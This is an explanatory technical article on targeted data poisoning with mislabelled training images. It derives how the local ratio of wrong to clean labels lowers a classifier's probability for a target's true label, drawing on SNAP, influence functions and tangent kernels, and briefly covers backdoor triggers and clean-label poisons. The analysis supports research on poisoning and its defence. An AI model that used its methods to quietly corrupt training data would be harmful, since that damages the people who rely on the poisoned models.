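# How Mislabelled Training Images Lower a Classifier's Probability for the Correct Label on Chosen Inputs

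## What is a mislabelled poison sample, and what does a classifier's probability mean?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "cat", "dog" and "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of thousands or millions of images, each labelled with a category. Some of these labels are wrong. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" is a mislabelled sample, and training on it makes the network more likely to classify similar pictures as dogs.

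A poison sample is a training example that someone has added or altered to change what a model learns, and the practice is called data poisoning. The simplest kind is a mislabelled poison sample, an ordinary image that someone has deliberately given a wrong label. The target is usually one test image or a group of similar ones. The poison works to the extent that it lowers the probability the trained model gives to the target's true label. Predictions on other images may hardly change.

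### From pixels to a probability

A network combines the pixel values of an image, layer after layer, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each category. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, but the differences between logits matter more than their individual values.

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For K categories with logits z_1 to z_K, the formula, as given in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023), is:

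p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a network with only three categories receives a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "frog". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The correct-label probability is the 0.844 for "cat", which mislabelled samples can lower.

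The usual measure of error in training a classifier is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The cat photograph has a loss of 0.17 if its recorded label is "cat" and 2.17 if its recorded label is "dog". The formula uses only the recorded label, so the loss is calculated the same way whether that label is true or false.

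Gradient descent then reduces the loss. The training program works out, for each weight, in which direction the loss rises, moves the weight a small step the other way, and repeats this for batch after batch of images. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use a simple rule for how steeply the loss rises with each logit. The slope is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the recorded label. For the cat photograph this gives:

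| Class | Logit | Probability | Slope if the label is "cat" | Slope if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.844 | −0.156 | +0.844 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.114 | +0.114 | −0.886 |
| Frog | 1 | 0.042 | +0.042 | +0.042 |

If one training step subtracted these slopes directly from the logits, the label "cat" would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.844 to 0.874, while the label "dog" would lower it to 0.534. Real steps change the weights instead, so the logits don't generally change by exactly these slopes.

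The wrong label moves the output much further because the network gave it a low probability. Li and colleagues prove that an example's gradient scales with 1 minus the probability of its recorded label, so a wrong label that the network gives a low probability has a much larger effect than a correct label it already predicts well. This effect shrinks as the network learns to predict the wrong label, which networks generally do if they train for long enough. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10N, a version of a standard image collection with new labels from human annotators. Between 9.0% and 40.2% of these labels are wrong, depending on how the annotators' answers are combined. After 40 passes through the data, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels.

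Training pushes a classifier towards probabilities that match how often each label occurs among images the network cannot tell apart, because that is where average cross-entropy is lowest. If the match were exact, a probability of 0.844 for "cat" would mean that about 84 out of a hundred pictures like this one are cats. This is why the amount of mislabelled data relative to clean data near the target (the local poison ratio) matters so much. But nothing guarantees a match for any particular image, and a network can give 0.99 to a wrong answer. Two networks with the same training data but different random starting weights will also usually disagree somewhat about the same picture, so comparing one clean model with one poisoned model gives only weak evidence, and careful experiments train many of each.

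### A large fall need not change the answer

The classifier's prediction is the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest logit. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. In the example above the margin is 2 before the mislabelled step and about 0.27 after it. It is still positive, so the prediction is still "cat", even though the correct-label probability has lost more than a third of its value. A change in the top label is a prediction flip. (Papers on poisoning also speak of "label flipping", but by that they mean changing a label in the training set.)

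If a target's correct-label probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the classifier still chooses the correct label, because all the other labels together have only 0.40. Someone who checks only whether the answer is right will miss the change, even though the total probability on wrong labels has grown fortyfold. The answer cannot flip while the correct label has more than half of the total probability. Below half, it depends on how the rest is spread. With ten categories, a correct label at 0.30 still ranks first if the other nine have about 0.08 each, but not if one of them has 0.40. Below 0.10 it cannot rank first, because at least one of the other nine must have more than 0.10.

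Probabilities are also an awkward scale near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks tiny, yet it cuts the probability of all wrong answers to a tenth. A rise from 0.500 to 0.509 is the same size on paper and changes almost nothing. For this reason researchers often plot log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds, which is also called a logit:

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
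| Logit of that probability | −4.60 | 0 | 0.41 | 4.60 | 6.91 |

On this scale, the fall from 0.99 to 0.60 is a drop of 4.19. A second drop of the same size would take the probability to about 0.02, which is a confident rejection of the true label. The first drop is therefore half of the total needed to reach that point, even though it left the predicted label unchanged.

The word "logit" can mean either a raw class score or the log-odds of a single probability. With two categories, the log-odds of the correct label equal the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. With more categories, the log-odds are lower because they compare the correct label with all the others together, while the margin compares it only with the highest-scoring one. The difference is at most log(K−1) for K categories, or about 2.2 for ten. For the cat photograph, the log-odds are 1.69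 and the margin is 2.

The log-odds scale also has a statistical justification. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a study of how to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data, compared the outputs of many separately trained networks on the same image. The log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, so their averages and standard deviations across models are informative. Neither the raw probabilities, which bunch up near 0 or 1, nor the cross-entropy losses follow a bell curve. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still treats the log-odds scale as a standard choice.

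### How this differs from other kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error rate on test images in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning because it aims to make the model useless, and warns that a large percentage of the data may need wrong labels for the attack to work. The attack also tends to be easy to notice, since ordinary accuracy figures drop.

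Targeted poisoning aims to change a classifier's output on chosen test images but not on others, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy. In a test set of 10,000 images, changing one prediction from correct to wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and lowering a probability without changing the predicted label doesn't affect accuracy at all. If the target is a group of similar images, the effect on overall accuracy depends on how common the group is.

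In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label, and then tends to assign the label to any image containing the trigger. Someone therefore has to put the trigger in the test image. Targeted poisoning leaves the test image unchanged, so inspecting it will not reveal the attack.

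Cinà and colleagues also separate attacks meant to cause a specific wrong answer from attacks meant to cause any wrong answer. This distinction matters for the choice of measure. Fifty cat pictures labelled "dog" strengthen a single rival label, while fifty with assorted wrong labels strengthen several rivals a little. Both sets could lower the probability of "cat" by the same amount, but the first is more likely to flip the prediction.

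*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change labels but not images from attacks that change images but not labels. The second kind produces clean-label poisons. In one common method, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a frog until the network's internal representation of it resembles its representation of the target, a cat. A person who checks the picture sees a frog labelled "frog" and has no reason to object, but the network learns to associate the target's features with frogs.

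Much of the research on targeted poisoning concerns clean-label poisons. NIST explains that the mislabelled case is too easy because an attacker who controls the labels can insert several mislabelled samples, and the model will learn the wrong label. That is a fair reason for attack designers to study other cases, but it leaves open how many samples are needed, how similar to the target they have to be, and how far the probability falls when the prediction does not change.

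The theory is older than neural-network image classifiers. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed learning when an adversary corrupts a fraction of the training examples. In 2011 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov studied support vector machines, an earlier type of classifier, trained on data with deliberately flipped labels. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

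### How wrong labels get into image datasets

Most wrong labels are accidents. Large datasets rely on paid crowds or automatic labelling, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) notes that both are prone to error even with checks in place. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the label often reflects the search query that retrieved the picture rather than what a viewer would notice first. Some categories are also hard for non-specialists to tell apart. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows a sidewinder that had been labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a near-identical snake.

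Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports a rate of 11.1% using the same annotations with slightly different counting rules, and 15.7% using another group's earlier relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so the error rate is uncertain by several percentage points. Northcutt and colleagues' 2021 figure of 5.83% is a lower bound because people checked only the images an algorithm had flagged.

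These figures describe test images. Poisoning concerns training images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about those, so the rates are at best a rough guide to how much accidental mislabelling a training set would contain alongside a poison sample.

Some people also mislabel images deliberately. Cinà and colleagues cite a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search results. This kind of attack is possible because it is common to collect training data from outside sources that nobody fully controls.

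### CIFAR-10

Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, according to the dataset archive at UCI (the University of California, Irvine). Krizhevsky describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided evenly among ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The categories do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could have counted as either automobiles or trucks, are left out.

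CIFAR-10's images are small, so it takes little compute to train the same network hundreds of times, which is necessary to measure a change in probability properly. Its labels are also unusually accurate. Guo compared the test labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that the most common vote differs from the label for 0.8% of images. Having so few existing errors makes the effect of added errors easier to measure, but it may also make CIFAR-10 unrepresentative, given the error rates in ImageNet.

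The poison share is the number of poison samples divided by the size of the training set. If 50 of the 50,000 training images are poison samples, the poison share is 0.1%; if only one is, it is 0.002%. If the training labels are about as accurate as the test labels, about 400 of them are wrong even without poisoning. Those errors are spread over the whole dataset, whereas an attacker can place all 50 poison samples close to a single target.

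## Why do wrong labels lower the probability that a classifier learns?

Cross-entropy training pushes a classifier's probabilities towards the label frequencies in its data, so wrong labels change the frequencies that the classifier estimates. The training still works correctly, producing a good estimate from data that contain errors.

### Why cross-entropy leads to frequencies

Suppose a network cannot tell 100 training images apart and so has to give them all the same probabilities. Ninety have the label "cat" and ten have the label "dog". If the network gives "cat" the probability a and "dog" the rest, its average loss on these images is

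−0.9 log(a) − 0.1 log(1−a)

The average loss is 0.69 at a = 0.5. At a = 0.99 it is 0.47, because each of the ten "dog" labels then has a loss of 4.6. The average is lowest, at 0.33, when a is 0.9, the share of "cat" labels.

A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes cross-entropy as the standard example of a strictly proper loss. The "true" probability here means the frequency of a label in the data, whether or not the labels are right.

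### The mixture of clean and mislabelled data

Let p be the poison share, so that a random draw from the training set yields a poison sample with probability p and a clean sample with probability 1−p. Take one input x, and suppose for now that many training images count as being "at x". Three more quantities are needed:

- q is the probability that a clean sample at x has the correct label.
- c is the fraction of the clean data that lies at x.
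- m is the fraction of the poison data that lies at x.

Clean samples at x then make up (1−p)c of the whole training set, and poison samples at x make up pm. Only the clean ones can have the correct label, and a fraction q of them do. The frequency of the correct label at x is therefore

q(1−p)c / [(1−p)c + pm]

Dividing the top and bottom by (1−p)c gives

new probability = q / (1+r), where r = pm / [(1−p)c]

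The local poison ratio r is the amount of mislabelled data at x divided by the amount of clean data there. With k mislabelled and n clean images at x, r = k/n. The poison share affects the learned probability only through r.

In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) derived this result for the probability of the wrong label, which is 1 minus the expression above when there are two categories. They studied a privacy attack in which someone mislabels records from a group of people to learn how common that group is in a private training set. If the group makes up a share t of the clean data and the poison samples resemble its members in general, then r = p/[t(1−p)].

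### One hundred wrong labels, spread out or concentrated

Take 50,000 clean images, add 100 mislabelled ones, and let the clean correct-label probability be 0.99. The poison share is about 0.2% however the 100 are placed, but the outcome depends heavily on where they fall:

| Clean images among which the 100 fall | r | New correct-label probability | Log-odds (4.60 when clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
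| All 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.988 | 4.41 |
| One category of 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.971 | 3.50 |
| A group of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 2.20 |
| A group of 200 | 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.66 |
| A group of 50 | 2 | 0.330 | −0.71 |

In the fourth row, the correct label's probability within the group has fallen by a third, while r is zero for the other 49,800 images.

The formula also implies that every target with the same r loses the same proportion of its correct-label probability, however confident the clean model was. But the log-odds fall more when the clean model was more confident, because the poison changes the odds from q/(1−q) to q/(1−q+r), and adding r has a larger effect when 1−q is small. An r of 0.01 reduces the odds from 999 to about 91 if q is 0.999, but only from 9 to about 8.2 if q is 0.9.

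### The SNAP theorem

Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022), in *SNAP*, developed the privacy attack further, using the model's probabilities as well as its predicted labels. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a classifier with two categories. Write v for the correct label, which most members of the targeted group have, and ṽ for the wrong label that the attacker gives to the poison samples. Then

φ̃ = log[ R + e^φ (1+R) ], where R = p / [π_v(1−p)t]

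Here φ is the log-odds of the wrong label in the clean model, and φ̃ is the same quantity after poisoning. As before, p is the poison share and t is the share of clean data that belongs to the group. The new symbol π_v is the fraction of the group's clean samples labelled v. The product π_v(1−p)t is the share of the training set made up of clean, correctly labelled group members, and R is the ratio of poison samples to those members.

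The theorem is the mixture formula written in log-odds. In the clean model, e^φ equals (1−q)/q. Substituting that into the theorem gives e^φ̃ = (1+R−q)/q, which corresponds to a probability of q/(1+R) for the correct label.

R differs slightly from r because R counts only the correctly labelled clean samples. Suppose 198 of the 200 clean images in a group have the correct label and someone adds 100 mislabelled ones. Counting gives a probability of 198/300, or 0.660, while the theorem uses R = 100/198 and gives 0.658. The difference comes from a step in the proof that equates the chance of drawing x with the chance of drawing x together with the label v, which is exact only if q = 1. In SNAP the attacker takes the poison samples from correctly labelled group members, so fewer of them fall at inputs where the clean labels are mixed, and the exact ratio of poison to clean samples at x is qR.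 The correction is negligible for a confident target, but for an ambiguous one with q = 0.6 and R = 0.5, the theorem gives 0.40 and the exact value is 0.46.

### Why one shared wrong label flips the prediction sooner

With more than two categories, the correct label's probability is q/(1+r) whichever wrong labels the poison samples have. Whether the prediction flips also depends on the probability of the most probable wrong label. Let u be a wrong label's clean probability. If all the poison samples have that label, its probability becomes (u+r)/(1+r), which is higher than the correct label's once r exceeds q−u. If the samples are divided equally among s wrong labels, each label receives only r/s, and a flip requires r to exceed s(q−u).

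Suppose "cat" has a clean probability of 0.99 and nine other categories share the remaining 0.01 equally. If all the mislabelled images have the same wrong label, the prediction flips at r = 0.989, or about one mislabelled image for each clean one, when the probability of "cat" has fallen to just under 0.50. If the mislabelled images are split equally among the nine wrong labels, the prediction flips at r = 8.9, when the probability of "cat" has fallen to 0.10.

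*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion for wrong labels that replace existing ones instead of coming with new samples. The tipping point is 50% wrong labels if each category's errors all go to one other category, and (c−1)/c if they are spread evenly over c categories, which is 90% for ten categories. These correspond to r = 1 and r = 9. At any single input, the most damaging wrong label is the one the classifier already ranks second, because its probability is closest to the correct label's.

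Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the difference clearly. These are the accuracies on clean test images for networks trained with CleanLab, a method that tries to remove mislabelled samples first:

| Labels replaced | One wrong label per category | Five wrong labels per category |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 50.7% |

In the first column, accuracy collapses between 40% and 60% wrong labels, as the theory predicts. In the second column, the predicted tipping point is 83%, but accuracy has already fallen far at 80%. Three other training methods gave the same broad pattern, but all four methods were designed to limit the damage from wrong labels, so the table does not give figures for ordinary training.

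A smaller study of a text classifier supports this. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, replaced 20% of the training labels. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points when the wrong labels were scattered and by 7.4 when each correct label had one fixed wrong partner. Each figure comes from a single run. The partner was also the option that clean models already confused with the correct one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentrating the wrong labels on one option from the effect of that option being easy to confuse. A ratio of 0.25 wrong labels to each correct one is far too low to flip a confident prediction, so the added errors were most likely on texts where the correct label was only slightly ahead to begin with.

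Khan and Misri also found that the probability can fall without changing the predicted label, as q/(1+r) implies. With 10% scattered wrong labels, accuracy showed no detectable change, but the model's average confidence dropped below its accuracy, as it did in every run with wrong labels. Some of that drop may have come from rescaling the probabilities after training to fit a held-back set of examples, because in these runs that set also contained wrong labels.

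### A check against networks trained on census records

Chaudhari and colleagues compared their theory with networks trained on Adult, a table of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Each record has 14 attributes, such as occupation and marital status. The networks had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The poison samples were records from a chosen group, such as women in sales, with the income label reversed.

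Members of a group do not all have the same clean log-odds, so the comparison needs a prediction for a whole distribution. Theorem 4.2 supplies one. It assumes that the clean log-odds of the wrong label follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The poisoned odds, e^φ̃, then have mean M and variance V:

M = R + (1+R) e^(μ+σ²/2)

V = (1+R)² (e^(σ²) − 1) e^(2μ+σ²)

Treating the poisoned log-odds as another bell curve gives them

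mean = log(M) − ½ log(1 + V/M²)

variance = log(1 + V/M²)

For example, a clean mean of −3 corresponds to a correct-label probability of about 0.95. If the clean variance is 1 and R = 0.5, the mean rises to −0.51, which corresponds to a correct-label probability of about 0.62, and the variance shrinks to 0.06. The variance shrinks because the poison adds the same amount, R, to every member's odds of the wrong label, and this soon outweighs the differences between members in the clean model.

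Chaudhari and colleagues trained networks at a range of poison shares and plotted the results for two groups, and the measured means and variances closely followed the predicted curves. They also used the theory to choose a poison share in advance for women in sales, at which the wrong label should win if the group made up 1% of the data but not if it made up 3.5%. The theory gave 1.23%, which corresponds to an R of roughly 1.25 in the first case and 0.36 in the second if nearly all group members have the majority label. At that share, the predicted labels alone were enough to tell which kind of training set a network came from in 98% of trials. This is better evidence than the plots because the predicted label had to flip in one case and not in the other.

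Still, this test used small networks, two categories and tabular data. The log-odds came from many members of a group, so the result describes groups and is weak evidence about one fixed target across retrained networks. Chaudhari and colleagues justify the second bell curve on the grounds that p is small, but the formula depends on R, which can be large in a small group even when p is tiny. They also found that the attack distinguished training sets less well with a six-layer network than with the two-layer one, by at least 17%, and attributed this to overfitting. Their experiments on face images, covered in a later section, test the formula less directly because they measured the attack's success.

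### Do image classifiers match label frequencies?

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the network's probability equals the label frequency at every input. A proper loss guarantees this only for a model that can represent any function and reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole population of data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple counterexample with logistic regression, which can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve along a single variable. If the label frequencies do not follow such a curve, even the best fit gives the wrong probabilities.

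In practice, the effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that untargeted wrong labels in 20% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points but lowered that of a random forest (a large set of decision trees) by less than 1 point.

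A model is calibrated if about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out as predicted, and likewise for other probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a neural network is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss on new data by much. They argue that networks trained on massive datasets plausibly meet this condition. Earlier image classifiers often did not, because they fitted every label in a small training set, such as CIFAR-10, and a low loss on that set no longer meant a low loss on new images. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes how cross-entropy then keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the network has stopped making training errors.

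Calibration would not be enough in any case, because it is an average over many inputs. In the earlier example of 100 mislabelled images among 200 clean ones, a network unaffected by the wrong labels would still give 0.99 to the correct label, overstating that label's frequency in the group by about 0.33. But the group is only 0.6% of the training set, so the error averaged over the whole set is about 0.002, which an ordinary calibration test would miss.

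Overfitted networks still reproduce label frequencies in the share of new images to which they give each label. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled CIFAR-10 as "animal" or "object" and then gave 30% of the cats the label "object", so that only 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a large network until it fitted every training label. On new images, it called roughly 30% of cats objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although no training label identified an image as a cat. In another test, they relabelled a fraction of one CIFAR-10 category as another. As they raised that fraction from 0 to 1, the fraction of misclassified test images rose roughly in proportion to it. A classifier that always chose the more frequent label would have made almost no such errors when the fraction was below one half, and would have misclassified the whole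 category when it was above one half.

In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019), Chen, Liao and colleagues found the same pattern with a 110-layer network trained on half of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other half. With 70% of the labels replaced at random, the network's predictions for test images of each true category had roughly the same frequencies as the labels on training images of that category.

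These experiments counted predicted labels and did not examine the probabilities. They suggest that in an overfitted network, q/(1+r) may describe the fraction of a group that keeps its correct label better than it describes the probability on each image. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.99, a network that matches frequencies would give the correct label a probability of 0.66 on every image in the group, and no prediction would flip. An overfitted network might give the correct label a probability near 1 on about two thirds of the images and near 0 on the rest. The group average would be the same, but a third of the predictions would flip at half the ratio that the theory requires for a flip. Whether an attacker's single target flips would then depend more on chance.

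### What counts as the same input

The derivation assumes that many training samples lie at x. This is plausible for the Adult data, where many people share most of their recorded attributes. But a photograph normally occurs once in a training set, with one label, so the frequency of the correct label at that exact image is either 0 or 1.

One remedy is to have several people label the same image. CIFAR-10N contains three human labels for each CIFAR-10 training image, and *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) treats them as three draws from that image's own label distribution. This makes q meaningful for a single image, but three draws are too few to distinguish 0.99 from 0.9. They also don't help with r, which requires counting clean and mislabelled images in the same place.

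Exact copies of the target lie at the same point as the target. In its theoretical analysis, *Chameleon* (2023), another study of privacy attacks, assumes that the prediction on the target depends only on the target, on whether its correctly labelled original is in the training set, and on the poison samples. If the original is absent, there is no clean data at that exact point, so the ratio is infinite and the formula would give the correct label a probability of zero after a single mislabelled copy. Other clean images of similar things must also affect the prediction, so "at x" has to mean in a neighbourhood of x.

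Nakkiran and Bansal define the neighbourhood by what the network can learn. They call a division of all images into groups a "distinguishable feature" if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of images with the group names as labels, sorts new images into the groups with an error rate of at most ε. They conjecture that a network which fits all its training labels will reproduce the label frequencies within such groups, with a total discrepancy of at most ε. They prove this, under mild assumptions, for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. If a third of the training images in a region have wrong labels, about a third of new images in that region will have a mislabelled nearest neighbour and receive its label.

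On this definition, r is the ratio of mislabelled to clean images within the target's group, and the group depends on the network. The errors were not confined to cats in a simple fully connected network that could not reliably tell cats from dogs. The pattern also did not hold when training was stopped early, because the network had not yet fitted the wrong labels.

The conjecture is much less informative about small groups because its error ε applies to the whole dataset. Cats make up 10% of CIFAR-10, so an ε of 0.01 still limits the discrepancy among cats to about 10 percentage points. But a group of 200 images is 0.4% of 50,000, so the wrong labels in that group could have no effect on the network's predictions and the network would still satisfy the conjecture with ε = 0.004. For a single target, it is unclear which images belong to the group, and r depends on how strongly training on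 one image changes the network's output on another.

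## How does training on one mislabelled image change the output on another?

A wrong label on one photo affects the classifier's prediction for another because both predictions depend on the same weights. A training step that makes the network more likely to call one cat a dog changes those weights, which also changes the output for other photos of cats.

### One training step

Let A be a mislabelled training image and T the target. A step of gradient descent on A changes T's logits in three stages:

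1. The loss on A has a slope for each of A's logits, equal to the predicted probability, minus 1 if the category is the recorded label.
2. Each weight affects the loss through A's logits, so its slope is the sum, over all categories, of the logit's slope times the rate at which that logit changes with the weight. The step moves the weight by minus this sum times the learning rate η, a number that sets the size of the steps.
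3. Each of T's logits changes by the sum, over all weights, of the weight's movement times the rate at which T's logit changes with that weight.

Multiplying these together gives

change in z_i(T) ≈ η × Σ_k K_ik(T, A) × [y_k − p_k(A)]

Here y_k is 1 for the label recorded for A and 0 for every other category, and p_k(A) is the probability the network assigned to category k for A before the step. K_ik(T, A) measures how similarly T's logit i and A's logit k depend on the weights. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the rate at which T's logit i changes with a weight times the rate at which A's logit k changes with the same weight. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel.

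In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) derive the same expression with an extra factor that converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

With ten categories, K is a ten-by-ten table for each pair of images. A simpler version assumes that each logit has the same similarity κ to its counterpart in the other image and none to the other logits:

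change in z_i(T) ≈ η × κ × [y_i − p_i(A)]

The change in T's scores is the learning rate η times the similarity κ times the prediction error on the mislabelled image A. If κ is positive, T's score for the wrong label rises and its other scores fall, each in proportion to the probability the network gave that category on A. Suppose A is the earlier cat photograph, mislabelled "dog", and the network gives it probabilities of 0.844 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "frog". If η × κ is 0.5, T's "cat" score falls by 0.422, its "dog" score rises by 0.443 and its "frog" score falls by 0.021, so the margin between "cat" and "dog" shrinks by 0.865.

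Training on A affects the logits most while the network still gives A's true label a high probability, because the error term is largest then. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls this term the error factor and notes that it is small when the output is close to the training label.

With two categories, the correct score falls and the wrong score rises by the same amount, so T's log-odds fall by 2 × η × κ times the probability of A's true label. If that probability is 0.99 for A and for T, one step has these effects on T:

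| η × κ | Log-odds after the step (4.60 before) | Correct-label probability after the step (0.99 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.61 | 0.974 |
| 0.25 | 4.10 | 0.984 |
| 0 | 4.60 | 0.990 |

If A is a copy of T, η × κ stays at 0.5 and the network trains on nothing else, six steps lower the correct-label probability from 0.99 to 0.974, 0.933, 0.845, 0.701, 0.538 and 0.405. The log-odds fall by 0.99 in the first step and 0.54 in the sixth, because the error on the wrong label is shrinking. But the probability falls fastest in the fifth step, by 0.163. The first steps change the scores most but the probability least, because a given change in log-odds has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1.

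In practice, a training step averages the gradients of a batch of images, which divides each image's contribution by the batch size. Most of the other images in the batch have correct labels.

### When clean and wrong labels balance

Suppose the training set contains n correctly labelled and m mislabelled copies of one image, with two categories, and let p be the current correct-label probability. Each clean copy raises the log-odds by 2 × η × κ × (1 − p), and each mislabelled copy lowers them by 2 × η × κ × p. The two effects cancel when

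n(1 − p) = mp, so p = n/(n + m)

This is the mixture formula for an image whose clean labels are all correct. With three clean copies and one mislabelled copy, the effects balance when the probability for the correct label is 0.75, because each clean copy then has an error of 0.25 and the mislabelled copy has an error of 0.75. At any higher probability, the mislabelled copy has more effect than the three clean ones together. At 0.99, for example, its error is 0.99 and theirs add up to 0.03.

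*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes a similar averaging effect for numerical labels in a network that aligned satellite images. If one input appears n times with independent label errors, learning the average label reduces the error by a factor of √n. Real datasets contain similar inputs more often than exact copies, so the size of the effect depends on how many similar inputs there are and how similarly the network processes them, which may differ from how similar they look.

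Exact copies force a compromise because no change in the weights can alter the output for one copy and not the others. Images that differ even slightly need not force one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training images is positive definite, which rules out exact copies, some small movement of the weights can correct any pattern of errors on those images.

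A large enough network can learn "dog" for a mislabelled cat and "cat" for a nearly identical picture with the right label. While the network still gives the two pictures similar outputs, the ratio of wrong to correct labels affects those outputs, but it does not necessarily determine what they are at the end of training. If the target is not in the training set, the network has no label to fit for it, and the output depends on the target's similarity to all the labelled images.

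### Which images are similar to a network?

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measured how the effect of a training step shrinks with distance. They trained networks on two artificial datasets, took a training step on one point, and divided the resulting change in the prediction at another point by the change at the trained point. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, this ratio correlated with the distance between the points at −0.97 and −0.92. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14, and a step could change predictions at distant points.

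Their analysis of a two-layer network with random weights suggests why. In a linear network, the relative change depends only on the inner product of the two images, a measure of their overlap. In a ReLU network, this inner product is multiplied by the fraction of the units active for the training image that are also active for the other image. Training on one image therefore has little effect on the output for another if the two activate few of the same units, even if their pixels overlap a great deal.

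He and Su also used these prediction changes to sort images from CIFAR-10. They trained a network to tell mammals from vehicles, without labels for the kind of mammal. They could still use the changes to divide the mammals into cats and dogs, so training the network for one step on a cat must generally have changed its predictions on other cats more than on dogs.

The similarities change during training, though. He and Su got better groupings from trained networks than from networks with random weights. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that the stronger effect on related images appears very early, well before the network reaches its final accuracy. Ren and colleagues note that the tangent kernel hardly changes during training in very wide networks, but *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) points out that it does change in networks of finite width. A value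 of κ calculated at one point in training is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of the whole run.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of one training example on a fully trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics into wider use in machine learning. For one extra example A added to n training examples, the estimate is

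change in the loss on T ≈ −(1/n) × g_T · H⁻¹ g_A

Here g_T is the gradient of the loss on the target T with its true label, and g_A is the gradient of the loss on A with its recorded label. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If A looks like T and has a wrong label, the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, and training on A raises the loss on T. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct-label probability, a rise of 0.1 multiplies that probability by about 0.90.

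The formula has the same terms as the single step, plus H⁻¹, which accounts for the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The more images constrain the weights in the direction A pushes them, the less A changes the model.

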